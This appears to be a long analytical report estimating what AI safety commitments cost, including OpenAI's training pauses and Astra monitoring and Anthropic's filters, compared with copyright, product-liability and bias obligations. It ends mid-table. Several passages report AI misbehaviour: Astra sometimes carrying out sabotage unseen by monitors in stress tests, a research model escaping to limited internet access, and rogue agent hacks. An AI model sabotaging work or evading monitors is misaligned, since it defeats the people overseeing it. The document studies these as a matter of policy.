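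The 20% in that headline is the most useful figure OpenAI has published about the cost of its safeguards. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

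OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run the model. If a training job uses $10 million of inference, monitoring adds about $2 million. The percentage for the whole job would be smaller, because training also uses compute to update the model. OpenAI added that the overhead varied substantially between kinds of work.

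OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert the 20% overhead into dollars. Monitoring $1 billion of inference a year would add $200 million, and monitoring $5 billion would add $1 billion. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. It added monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. Monitoring could become the larger expense, because its cost grows with the number of customers and continues as long as they use the model.

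OpenAI restricted sales of Astra at launch. Customers could use it for defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to the advanced functions, and trusted customers were to get access later.

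Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Its monitoring could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users could review the action and continue, but for customers who reached the model through their own software, the task would stop.

Some of these sales may have come later. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November, nine weeks after Astra. If customers who wanted the blocked functions bought GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI lost only nine weeks of revenue from them.

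The delay to Astra itself is harder to measure because OpenAI never announced an earlier release date. Astra went on sale 27 days after the warning, so the warning can't have delayed it by more than that. If Astra added 5% to OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion, this part of the delay cost at most 27 days of those added sales, or about $185 million. The cost could be close to zero if Astra was never going to be ready before September.

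A pause in training costs a company less than leaving its chips idle would, because it can use them for other work. During the pause, OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and safety tests, and continued its other research and its work on customer products. It mainly lost time, and the value of that time depends on how close its rivals were.

### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

OpenAI paused work again less than three weeks after releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered more of the company's work than the one in August but was a few days shorter.

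It also led to a lasting restriction. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. Unlike the 11-day pause, this rule will apply to every future run, and OpenAI will have to find another way to train models for tasks that involve the live web. It has not published an estimate of what that will cost.

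OpenAI did not attribute the pause to a model crossing a threshold. But Astra was already Critical, and the framework required safeguards during the development of Critical models. If the research model was also Critical, a containment failure would have been a good reason under the framework to stop. We don't know how OpenAI had rated the model, so we can't tell whether the promise affected the decision to pause.

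### Separating the causes

A framework, a security incident, commercial caution or public pressure could each explain a pause, and several may have contributed in August 2026. The best clues to the cause are when each measure started and which models it covered. A measure that started before the Astra warning, or that applied to models OpenAI had never rated Critical, is unlikely to have come from the framework's rule about Critical models.

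| OpenAI's measure | Most likely main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop to research jobs that ran code or reached the internet | Security incident | Came immediately after it |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Security incident | Probably began before the Astra warning |
| Largest run on hold until 28 August | Both the incident and the framework | OpenAI cited its evidence on both |
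| Monitoring of models rated High | Security incident | Framework did not require it during development |
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools | Framework | Added on 7 August because of the possible rating |
| Limits on Astra's hacking functions | Framework | Helped OpenAI meet its standard for release |

On 18 August OpenAI described the two-week pause as something it had already done. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. The company may have seen early signs in its tests, but the formal duty had not yet taken effect.

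OpenAI's statements differ in emphasis. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made them more urgent. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that after the breach it had paused some training to strengthen its systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates the two causes most clearly. It describes strict controls on training and testing that followed the incident, and further safeguards that OpenAI added soon afterwards because of the possible rating. It also confirms that the framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company.

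Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. Only weeks earlier, it had argued that its safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. OpenAI would therefore probably have paused for a while even without a promise to do so. This is only one comparison, and the two companies' incidents were not identical, but it is a good reason to attribute only part of OpenAI's delay to its framework.

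OpenAI had also restricted a model earlier that summer without citing a threshold, when it paused employees' access to a model built for very long tasks. It did so because the model had failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used those failures to design new tests.

The evidence for commercial caution is indirect. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, and another breach could have made investors and customers nervous. But going public also gave them a reason to keep pauses short, because they would want new products. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom told Axios that how long OpenAI's effort lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

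Public pressure may also have influenced the pauses. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw them as a direct result of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed by early September. OpenAI titled its announcement "Pacing model development", using the letter's vocabulary. However, people signed the letter after the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI had stopped some of its research immediately after the breach, so the letter is unlikely to have caused that first step. It may have encouraged the company to extend its measures or publicize them.

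The framework still mattered. OpenAI named Astra's possible rating as one of two reasons for slowing down, and it restricted work specifically on that model. The framework seems to account for the additional safeguards on Astra and some of the delay to its development and release, and the breach for most of the first two weeks.

### What OpenAI's 2023 rule would have cost

OpenAI's original framework had separate rules for developing and releasing a model, and they would have affected Astra differently.

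The 2023 rule on development was probably no stricter than the 2025 promise to halt at Critical. It would have stopped work on Astra only if safeguards could not bring the rating down to High. Astra also might not have been rated Critical under the 2023 definition, which was harder to meet.

OpenAI never had to halt all development under the 2025 rule, because it had already put the new safeguards in place and restarted its largest run by the time it confirmed the rating. The pause would have cost more if OpenAI had treated the first warning as a crossing and stopped all development until 1 September. To its credit, OpenAI began paying for safeguards before it was sure that Astra needed them.

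The 2023 release rule was stricter than the one OpenAI followed. To lower Astra's rating to the required "medium", OpenAI would have had to show that the public could get only modest help with hacking from it.

A strict assessor might have declined to give a "medium" rating in September. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, so 8.5% got past it. OpenAI's additional filters would have caught some of those, and OpenAI had removed the most dangerous functions from general use. The assessor's decision would have depended on how many attacks got through all of these safeguards.

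If reaching "medium" had taken three more months, and Astra added 5% to OpenAI's revenue, OpenAI would have postponed or lost about $625 million in sales. This is more than three times the upper limit for the delay that the warning caused. The old rule would also have applied to every earlier model that OpenAI rated High, starting with ChatGPT agent, so its total cost could have been higher.

But OpenAI would have assigned the rating itself. It could have decided on 1 September that filters, monitoring and limited access made Astra "medium", and released it the same day. The original promise would have constrained OpenAI much more than the 2025 version only if OpenAI had applied it strictly or someone else had judged the result.

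The safeguards OpenAI used during development are also open to question. In tests that pushed Astra to misbehave, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage without the company's internal monitors detecting it. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra did this without instructions, and found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. An assessor who gave the monitoring little credit might still have kept the rating at Critical, and the 2023 rule would then have stopped development for as long as the rating stayed there.

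### Upkeep costs

Developers have published a few figures for upkeep, mostly in hours and staff. Before Opus 4 existed, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its filters and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that could bypass them across a whole set of dangerous questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on it. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, their work would be worth about $472,000, far less than the cost of running the filters. Testers spent another 1,700 hours attacking the 2026 system.

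Staff cost far more. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to need 5–10% of its employees, and by May 2025, 5.2% worked in security or related roles. In a company of 1,000 people who each cost $400,000 a year (both invented figures), that share would cost about $21 million a year. Only part of that would be due to the commitment, since a company without a framework would also employ security staff.

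Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, according to Nolan. At the same invented salary, they would cost $60 million a year, plus the value of the products they would otherwise have built. The transfer began before the July incidents, so those cannot have been the original reason. It is unclear whether the policy, the risks from Mythos Preview or ordinary security needs prompted it.

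OpenAI's commitments also require more ongoing work. During the September pause, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as a step towards the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI also has to provide secure workspaces for the outside assessors it began hosting in November, and it has built a central system for stopping AI jobs.

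The costs of the incidents themselves don't belong in this total. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The company would have needed to investigate even without a framework.

### Costs that nobody has disclosed

No developer is known to have disclosed its total spending on safeguards for any threshold, in dollars or as a share of revenue. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Anthropic has not said what its ASL-3 security controls cost or how much it still spends on filters.

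The companies have also not published how much revenue they lost from restricted functions, how many customers left because filters interrupted legitimate work, or what they would have spent on security without a framework. Without these figures, it is difficult to calculate the cost of the commitment, even where the total cost of a safeguard is partly known. Some of the information is commercially sensitive, and lost sales are hard to estimate even for a company with all the data.

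The two figures that would help most with Astra are the release date OpenAI was planning before 6 August and the amount of inference it now monitors. Readers could use the first to work out how much of the possible 27-day delay happened, and the second to convert the 20% overhead into money.

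## Pricing copyright, product-liability and bias obligations

Developers keep most of their spending on safeguards private, but court records often show what a company agreed to pay to end a lawsuit. This makes some present-harm obligations easier to price than a safety framework. Copyright is the easiest, because US law sets a range of damages per work and Anthropic has agreed to a very large settlement. Product liability is harder to price because chatbot makers have kept their settlements with bereaved families secret. Bias obligations are also harder, because most of the known cost of anti-bias rules falls on companies that do not build frontier models.

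| Obligation | Trigger | Who pays | What sets the amount | A payment | A claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying a protected work without permission or a legal excuse | Usually the model developer | A range per work, or negotiation | $1.5 billion, Anthropic | $3 billion, music publishers against Anthropic |
| Product liability | A defective product injures someone | The chatbot's maker, its partners or their insurers | The value a jury or settlement puts on the injury | Undisclosed, Character.AI and Google | Unstated, families against OpenAI |
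| Bias | Discrimination, or a missing audit or notice | Usually the employer, lender or software vendor | Lost pay, legal caps or fines per violation | $365,000, a tutoring company | Unstated, applicants against Workday |

The formula for these obligations has no capability threshold in it:

> Expected cost = (chance that someone brings a claim) × (chance that it succeeds or settles) × (amount) × (discount for delay) + legal fees + compliance spending + sales lost through product changes

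A settlement ends a dispute for an agreed amount, a judgment can change on appeal, a fine goes to a government, and compliance spending may recur every year. Adding a $3 billion demand to a $1.5 billion settlement would give a meaningless total, because the demand must first be multiplied by its chance of success.

### How US law prices a copied work

Under the US Copyright Act, a copyright owner can ask for actual losses or statutory damages. The court ordinarily sets statutory damages between $750 and $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was breaking the law.

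A copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. The award is per work, so a company that downloads a novel and then copies it a hundred times owes only one award. But owners generally qualify only if they registered the work before the infringement or within three months of publication. A developer's exposure therefore depends mostly on how many registered works it copied. A company that copies whole libraries can owe billions of dollars, even if each book sells for only a few dollars.

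### The Bartz settlement

Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in August 2024, accusing it of training Claude on books from unauthorized sources (IPWatchdog, *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History*, 2025). They alleged that it had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026).

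*Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. The $1.5 billion settlement therefore reflects the cost of piracy. The same ruling allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. At an illustrative price of $30 each, one copy of every book in the settlement would have cost about $14 million, or about 1% of what the company agreed to pay.

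The two sides agreed on terms in August 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved them on 20 July 2026. The $1.5 billion fund covers 482,460 works, or about $3,109 each (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). A book qualified only if its owner had registered the copyright in time and it had a standard identification number. Many of the other files were duplicates or didn't meet these requirements.

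The table applies different awards to the same list of works.

| Award per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the ordinary minimum. That could be a good bargain even for a company that expected a mild verdict, because a 10% chance of owing $14.5 billion has an expected cost nearly as large as the whole settlement. The authors also had reason to compromise. The court noted that they might lose at trial and recover nothing, and Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review the decision that let the authors sue as a group.

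The $1.5 billion settlement fund covers the fees of the authors' lawyers and the settlement administrator, so those fees do not add to Anthropic's costs. Anthropic pays its own legal fees on top of that amount.

### What Anthropic has paid and what it got

AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists four instalments for Anthropic's settlement: $300 million by 2 October 2025, $300 million after final approval, $450 million by 25 September 2026 and $450 million by 25 September 2027. If Anthropic kept to this schedule, it had paid $1.05 billion by early December 2026.

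Anthropic's stock market listing in November made the final $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). At the 12% discount rate used earlier, paying about nine months early costs the company roughly $37 million.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people appealed against the approval. The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, still listed the first payments to rights holders for the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award. Faisal reports that these payments went out that week and came to $2,203.56 per book. By default, the author and publisher of a traditionally published book split the money equally.

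The settlement released Anthropic only from claims about how it had acquired and copied the listed books. Authors can still sue over what Claude writes, or over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. Owners of 1,802 works opted out. They could claim up to $270 million for wilful infringement, compared with about $5.6 million at the settlement's rate.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files and certified that it had not used them in any commercial model, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement from Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. It did not have to withdraw or retrain Claude. Tod Cohen, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, said this "seems like a win for Anthropic". An order to retrain a model could have cost Anthropic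 far more than the settlement, because it would have had to pay for the computing again and might have lost sales in the meantime.

Cohen also pointed out that the settlement was less than 1% of Anthropic's valuation. It was much larger relative to revenue, at least at first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and later $11.5 billion in a single quarter. The settlement equals about a third of the 2025 revenue, but only 12 days of revenue at the later rate. Because revenue grew so fast, paying in instalments helped Anthropic more than a 12% discount suggests.

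### Copyright claims that nobody has paid

*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counts 113 suits brought by copyright owners against AI companies in the United States by 23 May 2026. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight more filed in November. The number of suits is a poor guide to their cost, which also depends on the number of registered works in each suit, the likely award per work and the chance of success.

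The older of two suits by music publishers against Anthropic, from 2023, covers 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). With one award per song, damages would range from about $374,000 to $75 million. At the Bartz rate, they would be about $1.6 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling.

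Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* gives a figure of $3 billion for the newer suit. The suit concerns more than 20,000 songs, and the figure assumes that the publishers win on every song and get the legal maximum of $150,000 each time. At the Bartz rate, the claim would be worth about $62 million.

Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the publishers' claims in early November but allowed the publishers to try again. If an amended claim had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of ending in a payment at the Bartz rate, its expected cost would be about $19 million, less than 1% of the headline figure.

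The largest uncertainty is whether training itself is fair use, an exception in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Alsup ruled that it was, but his ruling does not bind other judges. According to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that courts had not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to training. If higher courts decided that training required permission, developers could owe money even for books they had bought. Five million registered works at the Bartz rate would cost $15.5 billion. If they accepted the fair-use defence, most of the remaining exposure would come from pirated copies and from models that reproduce protected text.

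Meta won on this question in June 2025, when a different judge rejected authors' claims over its training because they had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. But he left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* that Meta could owe "staggering damages" if it lost on that claim.

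### Later settlements, a judgment, a fine and licences

None of the later copyright settlements described here has a public price. Universal Music settled with Udio, which makes an AI music generator, on 29 October 2025. Copyright Alliance describes the settlement as combining compensation with licences. Warner Music settled with Udio three weeks later and also with its rival Suno, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025*. These deals are weak evidence about frontier developers, since Udio and Suno are much smaller and music is their entire product.

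In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI liable for damages in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA over the lyrics of nine songs. The court did not set an amount, and OpenAI could appeal. In March 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises to news publishers. Part of the fine was for training Google's chatbot on the publishers' content without telling them.

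Developers also pay publishers for permission to use their work. The Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's 2025 agreement with The New York Times at $20–25 million a year. Only part of this money is compliance spending, because the companies also get fresh news and the right to show it to users. OpenAI might have paid for some of these benefits even if copyright law had allowed it to train on old articles for free.

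In 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year training licence, with the money split equally between author and publisher. Anthropic paid less per pirated book in the Bartz settlement, but the settlement did not cover future use, as the licence would have. If training is fair use, a developer can buy a single copy of a book for far less than either amount.

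### Suits over chatbots and self-harm

Product liability, unlike copyright, has no range of prices. A family that sues has to show that a product was defective, or that its maker was careless, and that this caused the injury. A jury then values the loss and may add punitive damages. Awards can vary enormously between similar cases, and companies often settle before a verdict.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to artificial characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of them. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The opposite ruling could have ended much of the case, so this one considerably raised the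 amount the companies could expect to pay.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the amounts, so we cannot tell whether they paid thousands of dollars or many millions.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI still faced wrongful-death claims in July 2026.

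California does not let plaintiffs state an amount in a wrongful-death complaint, so the families' filings there do not include one. If OpenAI faced eight such claims, each with a 50% chance of costing $10 million, its expected cost would be $40 million before legal fees. With 80 claims, it would be $400 million.

The number of future claims may therefore matter more than the price of the first one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them will never have a legal claim, and telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts does not mean that the chatbot caused harm. But the company has to handle sensitive conversations with about that many people each week.

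### Age checks and other product changes

Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The company had said that minors made up less than 10% of its users. If so, it directly lost at most a tenth of its audience to the ban, though some teenagers may have lied about their age when they signed up.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In January 2026 it began rolling out software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI has to pay for these checks and may lose adult users who find them intrusive, but it has not published the cost.

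Besides the lawsuits, a California law was another reason for the changes. Since January 2026 it has required makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to software. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher, which sets a fixed minimum similar to the one in copyright law. If a court found one violation for each of 10,000 injured users, the minimum would total $10 million.

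### What insurers will cover

Insurance can transfer much of a liability from the developer to an insurer in return for a regular premium. The Financial Times (FT) reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would pay only a fifth of a settlement as large as Anthropic's. The FT also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to pay future claims.

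Other insurers were trying to limit their exposure. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with exclusions for AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, made exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026.

This is evidence that insurers find the risk difficult to price, not that they expect enormous losses. They worry especially about a single defect that injures thousands of customers, because the claims would arrive together. If insurers refuse to cover that risk, the developer bears it.

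### Who pays for bias

Ordinary discrimination law already applies when an employer or landlord uses software to make a decision. The known payments are small and come mostly from companies that use or sell such software.

| Company | What it does | Settlement | Alleged discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup, 2023 | Hires tutors | $365,000 | Software rejected older applicants |
| SafeRent, 2024 | Scores tenants for landlords | About $2.3 million | Scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers |
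| Earnest, 2025 | Lends to students | $2.5 million | Underwriting put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at a disadvantage |

Together these settlements come to about $5.1 million, so the Bartz settlement is roughly 290 times as large. None of the three companies develops frontier models. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent expert had validated the score, and this change to its product could have cost it more than the settlement payment.

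*Mobley v. Workday* could be much larger. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer rejected him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers who used its tools. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age-discrimination claim, without deciding whether the software discriminated.

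Workday said in Mobley's case that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Multiplying that figure by an award per person would overstate Workday's liability, because one person may have applied many times and most rejections probably had nothing to do with age. As a rough comparison, iTutorGroup's settlement covered more than 200 applicants, so each would have received at most about $1,800. If 100,000 people joined Mobley's claim and each received $1,800, Workday would owe $180 million.

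The agency ruling allows a cost to shift from the employer to the software vendor. A frontier developer whose model the vendor uses would pay only if the ruling were extended to it as well. A developer that sells its own hiring tool would be more exposed.

### New York City's audits

Since July 2023 New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers have to publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

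The city did not set a price for these audits, and there is no reliable official estimate of what employers spend on them. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation. A full year of unaudited use could bring about $546,000 in fines.

Employers rarely face anything like that. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues examined 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether their own tools do. Developers have the same kind of discretion when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

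The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. If an employer in breach had a one-in-17 chance of facing the maximum fine for a full year, its expected fine would be about $32,000. An employer that cared only about money would skip any audit that cost more.

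### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a much broader law in May 2024. It would have required both developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that applies from January 2027 and focuses on notices, explanations and human review. The legislature's fiscal notes estimate the state's own spending, so they don't help much in predicting what companies will pay. Of the changes to the law, dropping the duty of care probably reduced developers' expected costs the most, because that duty could have exposed them to claims over their customers' decisions.

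The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those for hiring, education and credit. Their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

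The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that the provider of a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000–7,500 on checks. It estimated that each organisation using the system would spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight.

If ten employers used one hiring system for three years, they would together spend €195,000 and the provider about €12,000, taking the midpoint of each range. The employers would therefore bear 94% of the cost. The law also requires the provider to have a quality management system, which is a set of internal procedures. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021) puts the cost of setting one up at €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. If the provider did not already have one, its three-year bill would rise to about €487,000 and the employers'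 share would fall to 29%. A provider with several products could spread this expense across them.

The provider in this example is the company that sells the hiring system, and it may have built that system on another company's model. The model's developer would mainly have to give the provider technical information. The cost estimates were made before the law was final and before chatbots became widespread, so they are better evidence of how the cost is divided than of how large it will be.

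### How immediate the costs are

Years can pass before a company pays for a present harm. The delays in the table are counted from the harmful act or from the adoption of a new law.

| Obligation | Starting point | First payment, settlement or enforcement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz | Anthropic's downloads from the pirate site LibGen, June 2021 | First instalment, October 2025 | 52 months |
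| Garcia | Her son's death, February 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York City's audits | Law adopted, December 2021 | Enforcement, July 2023 | 19 months |
| Colorado's AI law | First version signed, May 2024 | Due to apply, January 2027 | 32 months |
| EU rules for high-risk hiring systems | Act in force, August 2024 | Due to apply, December 2027 | 40 months |

Once Anthropic had downloaded the pirated books, their owners could sue, and the company could not cancel their claims by editing a policy. The legal exposure was therefore immediate, but the cost came later, as Anthropic took more than twice as long to pay for the books as it did to activate its ASL-3 safeguards.

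Governments can still weaken the obligations, as Colorado and the EU have done. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to give less priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others. Many complaints about biased software take this form. The federal employment agency then moved to close its pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue on their own, as Mobley did, but fewer are likely to because they have to find lawyers and pay for the evidence.

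The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software will not have to prove that its maker was careless. They will still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused their injury, though courts can presume either when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

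## Setting the two kinds of cost side by side

The worked example assumed that keeping a promise would cost $500 million. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, so we can now replace that invented figure with a rough estimate for one real promise, the ASL-3 safeguards that the company described in September 2023 and switched on in May 2025. We can then compare the estimate with the costs of three obligations related to present harms: the pirated books in the Bartz case, the wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, and a possible bias claim over a hiring tool built on a developer's model.

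Many inputs remain guesses. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of the cloud companies that supply its computing power and resell its models.

### What the ASL-3 safeguards cost

The best public figure for the cost of the filters comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts it at "close to 5% of total inference costs" for some models in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% for the newer version of the filters.

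To turn these percentages into money, we need to know what Anthropic spends on inference. MindStudio's *Why Anthropic's 70% Inference Margins Matter for Your API Costs* relays an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38% to 70% in a year. If so, the cost of running the models fell from 62 cents to 30 cents per dollar of revenue. The estimate is second-hand but compatible with the accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports this expense for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Inference at 30% of revenue would have cost $4.9 billion, leaving about $4 billion of the expense for training and research.

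The table shows the estimated cost of the safeguards from July 2025 to June 2026, roughly their first full year. Anthropic's revenue in those twelve months was about $19.7 billion.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference cost, as a share of revenue | 30% | 40% | 62% | SemiAnalysis; middle assumed |
| Share of inference behind the filters | 50% | 75% | 100% | Assumed |
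| Filters' share of that cost | 1% | 3% | 5% | Anthropic and Amodei; middle assumed |
| Cost of the filters | $30 million | $177 million | $611 million | Calculated |
| Sales lost to mistaken refusals | $10 million | $39 million | $75 million | Assumed: 0.05%, 0.2% or 0.38% of revenue |
| Extra security due to the promise | $10 million | $40 million | $100 million | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$50 million** | **$256 million** | **$786 million** | |

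The middle estimate of the safeguards' cost is 1.3% of revenue. In September 2023, nobody at Anthropic could have counted on revenue of $19.7 billion. PYMNTS reports that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, which implies only about $380 million in 2024. Suppose that in 2023 the company expected to earn $2 billion in the safeguards' first year and to spend the same 1.3%, or $26 million, on them. Suppose it also put the chance of reaching the threshold at 0.9, of declaring it at 0.8 and of keeping the promise at 0.9. Discounted at 12% a year over a 20-month delay, the expected cost would have been $14 million. It would have been about $500,000 if each of the three chances was 0.5 and the safeguards cost as little as in the low column, and $57 million if each was 0.95 and they cost as much as in the high column.

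By the middle estimate, the promise became about 18 times as expensive between publication and its first full year in force. Growth in Anthropic's sales accounts for a factor of almost ten. Distance, discretion and the freedom to rewrite the text, the three features critics usually emphasize, together account for a factor of less than two.

### The four duties compared

| Duty | Low | Middle | High | Assumptions |
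|---|---|---|---|---|
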